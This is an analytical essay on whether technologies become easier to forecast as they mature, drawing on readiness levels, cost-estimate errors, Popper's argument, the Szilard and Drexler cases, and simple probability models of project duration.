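# Does Technology Become More Predictable as It Moves from Science to Industry?

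## The claim and the terms it needs

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict what people will be able to build, when they will build it, how well it will work and how widely it will spread. Governments and firms use it to decide which research to fund, which weapons to order and which factories to build. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became an organised discipline after the Second World War because the United States government wanted to know which new fields would matter to its armed forces. A committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed the prospects for the Army Air Forces in 1945, and the RAND Corporation, a research institute set up soon afterwards, did similar work for the Air Force.

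People who make or use technology forecasts commonly hold that a technology gets easier to predict as it matures. On this view, nobody can say what will come of a technology while its science is unknown. There are fewer surprises once engineers work from principles they understand, and by the time factories mass-produce the technology, next year's model is largely predictable. Different versions of this idea appear in cost-estimating manuals, studies of weapons development, energy scenarios and the philosophy of technology. The differences matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies build AI systems on an industrial scale without an agreed theory of what those systems will be able to do. AI should therefore be easy to forecast if predictability comes from large-scale production, but hard if it comes from scientific understanding.

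### Three versions

The weakest version of the claim is that estimates of a single project's final cost, completion date and performance become more accurate as the work proceeds. GAO's *Cost Estimates in Acquisition*, guidance from the office that audits federal spending for the US Congress, calls this effect by its common name, the "cone of uncertainty". Early in a programme, managers know little about what it will require. The estimate becomes more certain as they learn more and as actual costs replace guesses.

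A stronger version of the claim compares different projects. Suppose one team is modifying a cargo aircraft around engines that already fly, while another is building a missile with new guidance and new propulsion, and both have five years to go. The missile team's forecasts should be less accurate because its project seeks a larger technological advance, meaning that it goes further beyond what anyone has already built and tested. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, a RAND study of military projects, put forward both versions and treated the second as a consequence of the first. That inference assumes that a modest project effectively starts at a stage of development that an ambitious one has yet to reach, because other people have already built its parts. This is plausible for the cargo aircraft, but less so when the novelty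 lies in how the parts are combined, and the National Research Council observes that the most disruptive effects often come from joining technologies that engineers already understand well.

The strongest version of the claim is that nobody can forecast a date for a technology before the science behind it exists. The International Energy Agency adopts this as a working rule in *Innovation needs in the Sustainable Development Scenario*. The scenario runs to 2070 but includes only technologies with at least a large working prototype, on the ground that nobody can predict the emergence of technologies unknown today. In *Science Forecasting*, written for defence planners, May (2001) says that by definition nobody can predict a scientific revolution in detail, though he thinks we can identify many of the factors that turn a breakthrough into usable technology.

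This third version can be read in two ways. On the milder reading, the forecaster may still give a date, with a very wide range around it. On the harsher reading, a wide range is as unfounded as a narrow one, because unknown science involves a kind of uncertainty that people cannot express in probabilities. *Types of Technological Innovation in the Face of Uncertainty* (Chiffi, Moroni and Zanetti, 2022) distinguishes this deeper kind, which includes uncertainty about which options exist, from uncertainty that people can express in probabilities, though it applies the distinction to innovation in general. If forecasters put probabilities on undiscovered things and those probabilities matched the outcomes over many cases, that would be evidence against the harsher reading.

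Evidence for one version may not support another. Marshall and Meckling studied only projects that turn tested ideas into equipment, and left out inventions such as the first jet engine and the transistor. Their figures therefore cannot be used to test the third version, though they may be relevant to the other two.

### The argument behind it

Set out in full, with its application to AI, the argument has four premises:

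1. Nobody can forecast science that nobody yet knows.
2. Engineering works within known principles, so fewer things can surprise the people who do it.
3. Forecast errors therefore shrink from stage to stage.
4. AI lacks such principles, so nobody can forecast its capabilities with confidence.

The first premise is close to a truism if it concerns the content of a discovery, since anyone who could state that content in detail would already have made the discovery. It is much more open to dispute if it also covers what known physical law would allow people to build. The second premise assumes that science comes before engineering, but critics say that engineering has often come first. Past forecasts can test the third premise more directly than the other two, but its "therefore" still needs separate support, because errors might shrink for reasons unrelated to known principles.

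The fourth premise could be false even if the first three are true. Under premise 2, known principles are *sufficient* for good forecasts, but premise 4 follows only if they are *necessary*. A quantity that nobody can explain may still follow a steady trend, and a forecaster who extends the trend may do well.

### Stages of development

A technology's stage of development is how far it has come from an unexplained effect, through laboratory demonstration and engineering development, to industrial production and wide use. It is usually measured by technology readiness level, or TRL. According to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*, NASA researcher Stan Sadin drew up the first version of the scale in 1974 with seven levels, and the agency moved to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper (Mankins, 1995), defines the nine levels. At level 1, researchers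 have observed and reported the basic principles. At level 2, someone has proposed a use, but no experiment supports it yet. Level 3 requires a proof of concept. At level 4, the components work together in the laboratory, and at level 5 they do so in realistic conditions. Level 6 requires a prototype demonstrated in those conditions, and level 7 requires one near full scale, demonstrated where the technology will be used (for NASA, space). At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked on a real mission.

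The lithium-ion battery, the rechargeable cell in phones and electric cars, shows how a technology moves along this scale. The dates come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019); the levels are approximate. In 1965 the chemist Walter Rüdorff showed that titanium disulfide, a layered crystal, can take in lithium ions between its layers (level 1). M. Stanley Whittingham, working with the oil company Exxon, proposed such materials as battery electrodes in 1973 (level 2), and a working rechargeable cell followed in 1976 (levels 3 to 4). Exxon went on to build larger cells. But the negative electrode was lithium metal, which grew needles called dendrites when the cell was repeatedly charged. These could pierce the barrier inside the cell, causing a short circuit and a fire. The problem was hard to solve, and commercial development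 largely stopped.

The work went back to the laboratory. In 1979–80 John Goodenough's group at Oxford found that cobalt oxide made a better positive electrode. In 1985 Akira Yoshino's group at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei found a form of petroleum coke that could replace the lithium metal. The group then dropped weights on the new cells by remote control to see whether they would burn (levels 5 to 6). They did not, and a commercial battery went on sale in 1991 (level 9).

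The first product came fifteen years after the working cell of 1976, though anyone who saw that cell might reasonably have expected one within a few years. Both electrodes had been replaced by then, and the only main ingredient that stayed the same was the electrolyte, the liquid that carries the ions.

The scale leaves out stages at both ends that matter to the claim. Level 1 begins after research has yielded a principle, so most of what the third version is about comes before level 1. Level 9, the highest, marks successful use but doesn't cover wide adoption. The IEA has therefore added level 10, for products that are competitive but still need work before they fit into larger systems, and level 11, for technologies that have achieved "predictable growth". Finding that level-11 technologies are easy to predict would not be evidence for the claim, because a technology must already be predictable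 to be placed at that level.

A technology does not keep its level when engineers change it. In Mankins's example, a new engine for an existing launch vehicle starts again at a lower level, while the old engine remains at level 9. The IEA adds that stages overlap and that one technology can be at different stages in different markets. So batteries have no single level, and a forecast about them has to name the design and the use.

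### What a forecast can be about

How predictable a technology is depends on which property we are trying to predict. Five matter here: whether the technology is possible, when it will work, how well it will work, what it will cost, and who will use it.

Forecasts that a technology is possible are the easiest to make and the least informative. Marshall and Meckling complained about the phrase "technically feasible". If it means only that no physical law forbids a device, almost every serious proposal qualifies. If it means that engineers can build the device at an acceptable price within an acceptable time, nobody can check the claim until someone specifies the price and the time. Forecasts of a single property have the same problem, because a project team can trade one property for another, such as by spending more or accepting a slower aircraft to meet a deadline. In the military projects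 that Marshall and Meckling examined, contractors faced heavier penalties for missing performance targets than for running late or over budget, so they usually let cost and schedule slip. Judging the forecasters only on performance would therefore have made them look more accurate than they were.

Performance can also be predictable at a stage when timing is not. While the work was still in the laboratory, Goodenough reasoned from chemistry that an oxide electrode should give a high voltage, and measurement confirmed it. During the same years, graphite looked like an attractive replacement for lithium metal, but it fell apart in the electrolytes then in use. Around the time of the 1991 launch, researchers found that solvents containing ethylene carbonate, which most had passed over because of its high melting point, form a protective layer on the graphite. Probably no one in 1980 could have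 predicted when that discovery would come.

Use is a separate matter because it depends on people other than the engineers. The US military developed the satellite positioning system GPS for its own needs, and the National Research Council lists pet locators and treasure-hunting games among the uses its creators never imagined. Many working technologies have few users. Only 20% of the energy technologies that were already commercially available in 2020 have advanced further since, according to the IEA's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026), and about 115 of the 640 entries in the agency's guide are on the market but undeployed.

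### Bias, spread and the cost factor

Forecast errors have two parts, bias and spread. Bias is the average error in one direction, as when estimators consistently set costs too low. Spread is the variation that remains after correcting for bias. A convenient measure for costs is the cost factor, which is a project's latest estimated or actual cost divided by its earliest estimate. A factor of 1 means the first estimate was right, and a factor of 3 means the cost tripled.

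Take four invented projects, each with an early estimate of 100 million dollars.

| Project | Final cost (millions) | Cost factor | Final cost divided by corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 200 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| C | 250 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 400 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

The bias is the average factor, 2.5. A buyer who knows it can multiply every early estimate by 2.5 and expect to pay 250 million, which is right on average. The spread is the variation that remains after this correction. Project A still costs 40% less than the corrected estimate, and project D costs 60% more. If the four factors had been 2.4, 2.5, 2.5 and 2.6, the bias would have been the same, but the corrected estimates would have missed by at most 4%.

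The distinction matters because bias can have causes unrelated to knowledge. Marshall and Meckling blamed much of it on incentives, since a contractor gained by bidding low and lost little when costs rose. If estimates become more candid once the contract is signed, cost factors will fall even though nobody has learned anything about the technology. Spread is the better guide to ignorance, but it is imperfect because ignorance can also produce bias, as unforeseen problems seldom make a project cheaper.

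A cost factor also combines two kinds of error, mispricing a given design and failing to foresee changes to it. Estimators whose figures prove wrong tend to say that they priced a different product. Marshall and Meckling rejected this excuse because buyers treat the early estimate as the price of the promised performance, whatever design eventually delivers it. They suspected that design changes caused more of the error than mispricing did.

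### Stage and forecast horizon

When testing the claim, it is easy to confuse a technology's stage with the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. Forecasts about late-stage technologies usually have short horizons, and short-horizon forecasts are easier on any subject. In a hurricane forecast, for example, the range of likely positions widens with each day ahead, even though the science behind each day's forecast is the same.

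In development projects, arithmetic adds to the effect. Suppose a ten-year project will cost 100 million dollars and has spent 85 million by the end of its ninth year. An estimator who misjudges the remaining 15 million by half will miss the total by only 7.5%. In the first year, the same misjudgement would have applied to nearly the whole sum. The cone has narrowed even though the estimator has not become better at predicting unfinished work.

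A fair test therefore holds the forecast horizon fixed, comparing five-year forecasts for technologies still in the laboratory with five-year forecasts for those already on sale. Ignoring the horizon can hide a real effect as well as create a false one. For three of the most ambitious systems in Marshall and Meckling's sample, the earliest surviving estimates were made fairly late in the programme, so their errors were small. Adjusting for the date widened the gap in error between ambitious and modest projects.

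Nobody can hold the horizon fixed within a single project, because each year of work shortens it by a year. Comparing projects of different lengths avoids this problem. A three-year project on its first day and a ten-year project at the end of its seventh year both have three years left, but only the ten-year project has seven years of work behind it.

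## What can be predicted before the science is known

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known defence of the first premise, that nobody can forecast science that is not yet known, though he had politics in mind rather than technology. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he claimed to have shown by logic alone that nobody can predict the future course of history. He was arguing against "historicism", his word for theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws by which societies develop.

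### Popper's argument

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
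5. Therefore historicism aims at something that nobody can achieve.

The only step of Popper's argument that matters to technology forecasters is step 2, that future scientific knowledge can't be predicted. Popper found this convincing because anyone who could work out tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He admitted that this isn't a proof, but claimed to have a formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can predict its own future knowledge.

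The words "its own" limit the argument to knowledge that nobody has yet, because someone who already has the knowledge can often predict what others will learn. A chemistry teacher knows what the class will find in Thursday's experiment, and a secret weapons laboratory may know what its rivals will find when they try an experiment it has already done.

*Popper and the Course of History*, in Mises Wire, objects that Popper's claim about future knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now, but it doesn't follow that there is any. Similarly, a professor who tells a class that they can't answer the questions they can't answer hasn't shown that the exam contains such questions. The critic still expects surprising discoveries to continue, but as a conjecture from experience. This objection seems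 right, and it weakens Popper's argument more than the claim about technology, which needs only experience to support it.

Popper's conclusion is also narrower than his slogan. In a passage from the preface, quoted in naimisha_forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper limits it to developments that the growth of knowledge may influence, and he allows predictions that certain things will happen under certain conditions. This leaves room for fewer predictions than it seems to, because a forecast about something other than science can still fail if the forecaster doesn't know what science will discover. McDonough gives the example of Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from a finite food supply and a growing population and could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

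Astronomers predict eclipses unconditionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper explained this by saying that the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Technology has none of these properties.

So nobody can know the content of a future discovery in advance. But people can still predict that a discovery will come, estimate when, and assign probabilities to guesses about its content.

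### Discoveries that physicists expected

Physicists make such guesses routinely. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier independently calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune there. In 1964 several theorists, Peter Higgs among them, proposed a field that gives elementary particles their mass, which implied a new particle, now called the Higgs boson. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, announced its discovery on 4 July 2012. The theory did not fix the Higgs boson's mass, so they had to search a wide range.

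Popper's argument still holds in these cases because a hypothesis is not yet knowledge. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun, to explain it. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's method had worked before, but it failed this time because the answer required new science, and in 1859 he had no way to tell that it would.

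Gravitational waves, ripples in space that general relativity implies, are the better test of timing. Einstein predicted them in 1916. The American observatory LIGO searched with its first detectors from 2002 to 2010 and found none. In 2010 LIGO and its European partner Virgo estimated that improved detectors, at full sensitivity, would pick up between 0.4 and 400 mergers of neutron stars a year. Although this range spanned a factor of a thousand, most of it implied a detection within a few years. That was roughly right, as LIGO made its first detection on 14 September 2015. The source was a pair of black holes rather than neutron stars, and each was about thirty times as massive as the Sun, heavier than most astronomers had expected.

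This is weak evidence against the harsher reading of the third version of the claim, that any probability for an undiscovered thing is unfounded. It is weak because these researchers already had the theory of the waves and knew how noisy their instruments were. They mainly didn't know how many sources there were. No physicist in 1890 could have made a similar estimate for the discovery of radioactivity, which came in 1896, because no theory gave anyone a reason to look for it.

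### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good reason to think so, because physicists at the time split light nuclei by firing protons at them. Most of the protons missed, so the apparatus consumed far more energy than the reactions released.

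Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany, read about the speech in *The Times* the next day in London. He later said he was still thinking about it when he stopped at a street crossing and saw a way round the difficulty. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and nuclei don't repel neutrons because they carry no electric charge. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would spread through the material by itself.

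Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would do this. He first favoured beryllium and later spent time on indium, but neither works. The answer came from two chemists in Berlin who were studying something else. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. By March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn in New York, and a group in Paris, had found that the splitting releases more neutrons. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, a little over nine years after the Leicester speech and just under four years after Hahn and Strassmann's result.

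Rutherford was right about every method he knew of, but he wrongly treated those methods as the only ones. Szilard did not predict fission either, but he made a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed. He worked out what an unknown discovery would have to provide and what would follow if someone made it.

The case shows that a leading expert can be wrong to dismiss a technology while its science is incomplete. It doesn't show how often such dismissals are wrong, because people retell this story for its drama and don't retell the many correct dismissals of perpetual motion machines. It also doesn't show that bold forecasters deserve trust. In a 1914 novel, H. G. Wells had a scientist learn to make elements radioactive in 1933, and Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie did it in January 1934, but nobody would credit Wells with a method for predicting discoveries. To find how often experts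 are wrong, someone would have to collect forecasts before their outcomes were known and count the failures.

### Drexler on science and engineering

The engineer K. Eric Drexler accepts Popper's point that the content of new scientific knowledge is logically impossible to predict, but he denies that this extends to technology, whose future details he considers "merely difficult" to predict. He made the argument in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and repeats it in the expanded edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006). Scientists want to know something, and predicting it would mean already knowing it, whereas engineers want to do something and can describe what a machine will do before anyone builds it. When the cameras for the Voyager spacecraft were still only drawings, scientists predicted how sharp the cameras' pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but not what they would show.

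Drexler's main reason for confidence is that engineers can leave a safety margin. A suspension bridge stands as long as the stress in a cable, *s*, is less than the stress at which the cable will break, *b*, so its designer doesn't need to know either value exactly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designer estimates *s* at 400 units, give or take 25%, and *b* at 1,000 units, give or take 20%. In the worst case *s* is 500 and *b* is 800, so the cable holds. Errors that large would make the same estimates nearly useless for testing an exact theory of metals. The conclusion would also still hold if a better theory changed both numbers by a few per cent. Drexler points out that engineers still plan spaceflights with Newton's law of gravity, although Einstein's theory has replaced it.

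He gives another reason in his later book *Radical Abundance*, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering*. All but one of several rival scientific theories must be wrong, but engineers with several rival designs need only one that works. If three designs each have an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if all three depend on the same unproven step, the chance can be as low as 50%.

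Both arguments assume that the engineer knows which quantities to compare. Drexler's own example of Leonardo da Vinci shows what happens when the engineer does not. Leonardo drew ball bearings some three hundred years before anyone used them, and a superior form of gear tooth almost two centuries before anyone made it. He understood levers and geometry, and lacked only hard, accurate parts. But his flying machines could never have worked. The science of aerodynamics did not yet exist, so he could not calculate the forces on a wing and had no inequality to check.

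Leonardo was still right that some kind of flying machine was possible, because he had seen birds. A working example in nature can show that something is possible even when nobody understands how it works, and to that extent premise 1 is too strong. But such an example is evidence only for machines much like itself, so birds did not show that a helicopter was possible.

Drexler's other examples also don't support a claim as strong as "merely difficult". In the same chapter, he writes that physicists of the mid-1950s could see that microcircuits were physically possible, but that foreseeing the masks, etching and implanted ions used to make them "would have been impossible". In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman foresaw that tiny machines could direct chemical synthesis. Biochemists later learned to make DNA to order, but they used chemical tricks instead of such machines. So Drexler thinks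 people can foresee a capability, but not the method of reaching it.

Drexler also does not claim to predict the date or the cost. Engineers knew that the space shuttle was possible, but their forecasts of its first launch and its cost were wrong by years and billions of dollars. He compares technology to a race in which the finish line is predictable but the path and the pace are not. Natural law sets the finish line, and competition drives people towards it. Edge's *Drexler's Law* records this as his "First Law", that physical technology evolves towards limits set by physical law. In the book he adds the condition that the competition must not stop. It also seems necessary that someone wants the result enough to pay for it.

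### Rockets as the successful case

Drexler calls his method exploratory engineering. It means using known physical laws to work out which devices are possible before anyone has the means to build them. He cites the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published a study of space travel by rocket in 1903, as someone who used the method successfully.

The central result is an equation. A rocket's gain in speed is

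Δ*v* = *v*ₑ ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *v*ₑ is the speed of the exhaust, *m*₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, *m*₁ is its mass with empty tanks, and ln is the natural logarithm. Some modern round numbers show what it implies. Reaching orbit takes a Δ*v* of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Kerosene burned with liquid oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 3. The mass ratio must then be about 23, so propellant makes up some 96% of the rocket, and the structure, engines and cargo have to share the remaining 4%. That is very hard to build. If the rocket has two stages and drops the first when its tanks are empty, each stage has to supply only half the speed, and the ratio for each falls to about 4.8.

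According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers of the early twentieth century understood rocket physics well and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures reasonably accurately. They lacked the skills and metalworking techniques to build such vehicles, but those who studied the question were confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

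They were right, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957. But they could not have calculated the date from the equation. The launch came 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, and it might have come much later if governments had not wanted long-range missiles. Tsiolkovsky, like Szilard, is also an example chosen in hindsight because his idea succeeded. Between 1958 and 1965 American physicists and engineers worked on Project Orion, a spacecraft that would be driven by a series of nuclear explosions. The design broke no known law of physics, but nobody has built such a spacecraft.

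### Molecular nanotechnology as the hard test

Drexler applied the same method to matter at the molecular scale. In 1986 he proposed "assemblers", self-copying machines that would build objects by moving reactive molecules into position and letting them bond. In *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book, he replaced them with simpler desktop factories. By 2006 he had come to expect that a 10-kilogram factory would make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less, with raw materials making up most of the cost.

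In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler left generous margins on size and speed when he calculated how quickly a self-copying system could copy itself. He estimated that the system would need fewer than 150 million atoms, but allowed for a billion. He assumed that its arm could place a million atoms a second. Fast enzymes, the molecules that drive reactions in living cells, process nearly that many molecules a second, and he calculated that such a small arm could swing about fifty times faster than this required. At a million atoms a second, the system would copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. But the calculation assumes that each molecule will bond where the arm puts it, and no margin on size or speed would help if that assumption were wrong.

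Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped molecule of carbon, objected to the chemistry in 2001. He argued that the fingers of an arm made of atoms would be too thick to control all the atoms that take part in a reaction, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his machines would have no such fingers and would bring reactive molecules together at a chosen place, as the machinery inside cells does. In an exchange published in December 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make, and that pushing two molecules together doesn't generally produce the desired reaction. Drexler replied that his proposal relied on mechanically guided chemistry and did not need enzymes.

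Drexler and Smalley each thought he had won. Smalley's first objection does seem to miss what Drexler had proposed. Smalley later asked which reactions a machine could carry out in this way. Answering that required experiments, and Drexler had none to offer. A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006. According to Drexler, it found that the error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments. Drexler welcomed this as informed judgment at last, but the finding also meant that the margins were unknown.

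The physicist Richard Jones made a more careful case in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post from around 2005 on his blog, Soft Machines. He granted that *Nanosystems* contains no obvious errors or violations of physical law. He agreed that living cells prove molecular machines are possible, but said that cells work on quite different principles from Drexler's scaled-down mechanical engineering. At that scale, surfaces attract one another strongly, and Brownian motion, the constant random jostling of molecules, shakes every part. Jones thought Drexler's supporters seriously underestimated both effects, especially for machines meant to work outside a very cold vacuum. He also said that many vital components were still "black boxes", and that even the supporters disagreed about how to get from existing tools to the first machine.

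Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that promoted discussion of the idea, replied under the post that the proposal did not depend on diamond or any other particular material. He thought the important thing was to do engineering design at the molecular scale, and that the chemistry made little difference for many uses. The physicist Philip Moriarty disagreed, because problems with surface chemistry were likely to appear in every material. If he was right, the alternative designs would tend to fail together, so having several would do little to improve the chance that one works. Moriarty also pointed out that in the fifteen years since researchers at IBM first arranged single atoms, nobody had demonstrated even one of the building steps in *Nanosystems*.

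The forecasts with dates have done badly. Drexler quotes a NASA scientist who expected engineers to be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years of 1981, and Drexler agrees that only the timing was in doubt. In 1995, Drexler and six other futurists gave forecasts for the next thirty years, and he expected complete molecular assemblers by 2026. Soft Machines quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology as calling a molecular fabricator plausible within a decade. All these dates have arrived or passed, and as of October 2026 nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler or a factory of the kind Drexler described.

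He did much better with a forecast about computers. In 1986 he expected a worldwide system of linked documents within about a decade, and the World Wide Web appeared in that time. Small systems like this already worked in laboratories when he wrote, whereas no part of an assembler did. This contrast fits the claim that technology becomes more predictable as it moves from science to industry, though a single pair of forecasts proves little.

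Neighbouring fields have meanwhile advanced a long way. Physicists now place individual phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental quantum devices. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and protein design was the route to assemblers that Drexler first suggested. The 2025 prize went to three chemists for metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals with a precise molecular structure. Chemists make these by mixing ingredients that assemble themselves, without a machine putting the pieces in place.

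The economist Robin Hanson, who admires *Nanosystems*, wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler* (Overcoming Bias, 2013) that we can work out the consequences of physical law without learning much about how fast anyone will reach them. Drexler's conclusions are consistent with a few more centuries of steady progress or millennia of much slower progress. Hanson guessed that the field had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since 1986 and had one to three centuries to go. At a constant pace, those percentages imply about 63 to 243 more years, a little less than he guessed. He asked experts for better estimates.

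The missing machines are not strong evidence that Drexler was wrong about what is possible, because few people tried to build them. Moriarty knew of no group working on even the basic steps, and Drexler complains that the subject was taboo among American funders for a decade. But a claim that something is possible is hard to refute when it gives no date, so the survival of Drexler's claim since 1986 is little evidence that it is true.

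Jones and Drexler disagreed most deeply about whether the science was already known. Drexler relied on the laws of quantum mechanics, which physicists had established by the 1930s and govern every bond in his machines. Jones replied that nobody could yet say how surfaces and moving parts would behave at that scale, even though the same laws govern them. Knowing the laws was nearly enough for Tsiolkovsky, because his equation is short and engineers could measure the strength of aluminium.

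## Why engineering narrows the range of outcomes

According to premise 2, engineers meet fewer surprises than scientists because they work within known principles. But the basic laws alone did not settle the dispute over Drexler's machines. Economists and historians of technology have proposed several other kinds of knowledge that make engineers' work easier to forecast, and not all of them depend on science.

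### Fewer things to try

Nelson (1959) gives the simplest answer in *The Economics of Invention*. An inventor without a theory has to search by trial and error, as Edison did for his electric lamp. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 materials will work and the inventor tests one a day in random order. The search could take anything from one day to 1,000. A theory that rules out all but ten materials cuts the longest possible search to ten days. Nelson borrows the chemist James Conant's term "degree of empiricism" for the extent to which people in a field cannot predict the results of untried experiments.

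Nelson's example of a low degree of empiricism is the contact process for making sulphuric acid, in which chemists could work out on paper how most alternatives would turn out. They could calculate the best conditions for the reaction, but they had to run the process to find out that arsenic in the gas ruined the platinum catalyst. This damage is partly why the process, which Peregrine Phillips patented in 1831, became a major industrial method only around 1900.

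Nelson thought uncertainty usually falls as work moves from basic research towards engineering development. The British economist Christopher Freeman later ranked innovations on six levels of uncertainty in *The Economics of Industrial Innovation* (1974).

| Degree of uncertainty | Freeman's examples, abridged |
|---|---|
| True uncertainty | Fundamental research and fundamental invention |
| Very high | Radical new products |
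| High | Major new products; radical new processes in a firm's own plant |
| Moderate | New generations of established products |
| Little | Imitations, licensed innovations, modified products |
| Very little | New models of existing products; minor technical improvements |

Freeman used "true uncertainty" to mean the kind that people cannot express in probabilities, so his top level matches the harsher reading of the claim about unknown science. He ranked the levels by judgment and did not give a typical error for each. The ranking also mixes a project's stage of development with its ambition. Fundamental research is an early stage, but a new model of an existing car is a less ambitious project, and a radical product can stay just as radical through years of engineering. Freeman's list therefore gives more support to the claim as a comparison between projects than as a description of one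 technology over time.

In *An Overview of Innovation*, Kline and Rosenberg describe a similar range, from changing the colour of a car's paint to sending a man to the moon, and argue that uncertainty is strongly correlated with the size of the advance. The moon landing was a large advance, yet it met its deadline. In 1961 President Kennedy called for a landing by the end of the decade, and astronauts landed in July 1969. But NASA gave the deadline priority over cost, so meeting it is little evidence of how well anyone could have forecast the date and the cost together.

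### Listing the problems that remain

An engineer can often list the problems still to solve, whereas a scientist looking for an unknown effect cannot. A simple model shows how much the list helps with prediction. Suppose a team completes a project's steps one after another, and the time for each step follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two years. The chance of finishing a step in the next month is then the same however long the team has already spent on it, which is more realistic for a search than for building a factory. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, equals the mean for this distribution, so it is also two years for each step.

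If the team knows that there are five steps, the mean total time is 10 years. If the steps are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up to 5 × 2² = 20, so the standard deviation of the total time is √20, or about 4.5 years.

Now suppose that the team doesn't know the number of steps, *N*, and thinks that every number from 1 to 9 is equally likely. The mean of *N* is 5 and its variance is about 6.67. The mean time is still 10 years, but the variance of the total time *T* has an extra term:

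Var(*T*) = 5 × 2² + 6.67 × 2² ≈ 46.7.

The standard deviation is now about 6.8 years. Learning that there are exactly five steps would cut it by about a third without making any step easier.

Suppose next that the team has finished three of five known steps. The remaining two take a mean of 4 years, with a standard deviation of √8, or about 2.8 years.

| What the team knows | Mean time left (years) | Standard deviation (years) | Standard deviation divided by mean |
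|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 steps left, all equally likely | 10 | 6.8 | 0.68 |
| Five steps left | 10 | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| Two steps left | 4 | 2.8 | 0.71 |

Between the second row and the third, uncertainty falls in years but rises relative to the time left, so whether the project has become more predictable depends on the measure. An air force deciding when to retire its old aircraft needs to know the uncertainty in years, which is 2.8. For a manager who sets aside a reserve as a percentage of the remaining budget, the relevant figure is the relative uncertainty of 0.71, and the reserve needs to be a larger percentage near the end than at the start.

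Relative uncertainty falls only if the later steps are more regular than the earlier ones. If each of the last two steps had a standard deviation of half a year instead of two years, the ratio would be 0.18 rather than 0.71. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that engineering steps are this much more regular, which a list of the steps cannot establish.

The list may also be incomplete. Kline and Rosenberg describe a "false summit" effect, in which an innovator solves problem A, expecting to be finished, and finds problem B behind it. In the model, a team that began with one to nine possible steps, and has finished three without reaching the end, may have one to six left. The mean is 3.5 steps, or seven years. If the first three steps took six years, the expected finish has moved from year 10 to year 13. Even an unbiased forecaster would have to push back the date this way, because the projects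 that needed only one, two or three steps have already finished and only the longer ones are still running. Kline and Rosenberg add that good innovators tend to be optimists, which biases their forecasts because they underestimate how many problems remain.

In *The structure of invention*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) explains where the hidden problems come from. An inventor starts with a principle and then needs working parts to carry it out. Each part raises its own problems, which may require further parts, until people can physically deal with all the problems that remain. The principle of the jet engine is simply that gas pushed backwards pushes the engine forwards. But the compressor needs a system to stop the compressed air from surging back, and the turbine needs cooled blades and seals against leaking gas. Someone who knew only the principle could not have listed these requirements.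 The list tends to be complete only when much of the work is done.

### Testing parts separately

Arthur describes the main assemblies of a technology as largely self-contained, so engineers can work on them one at a time. Suppose a device has three parts and designers have ten candidates for each. If the parts don't affect one another, the designers can find the best of each with 30 tests. If the parts do affect one another, they may have to try all 1,000 combinations.

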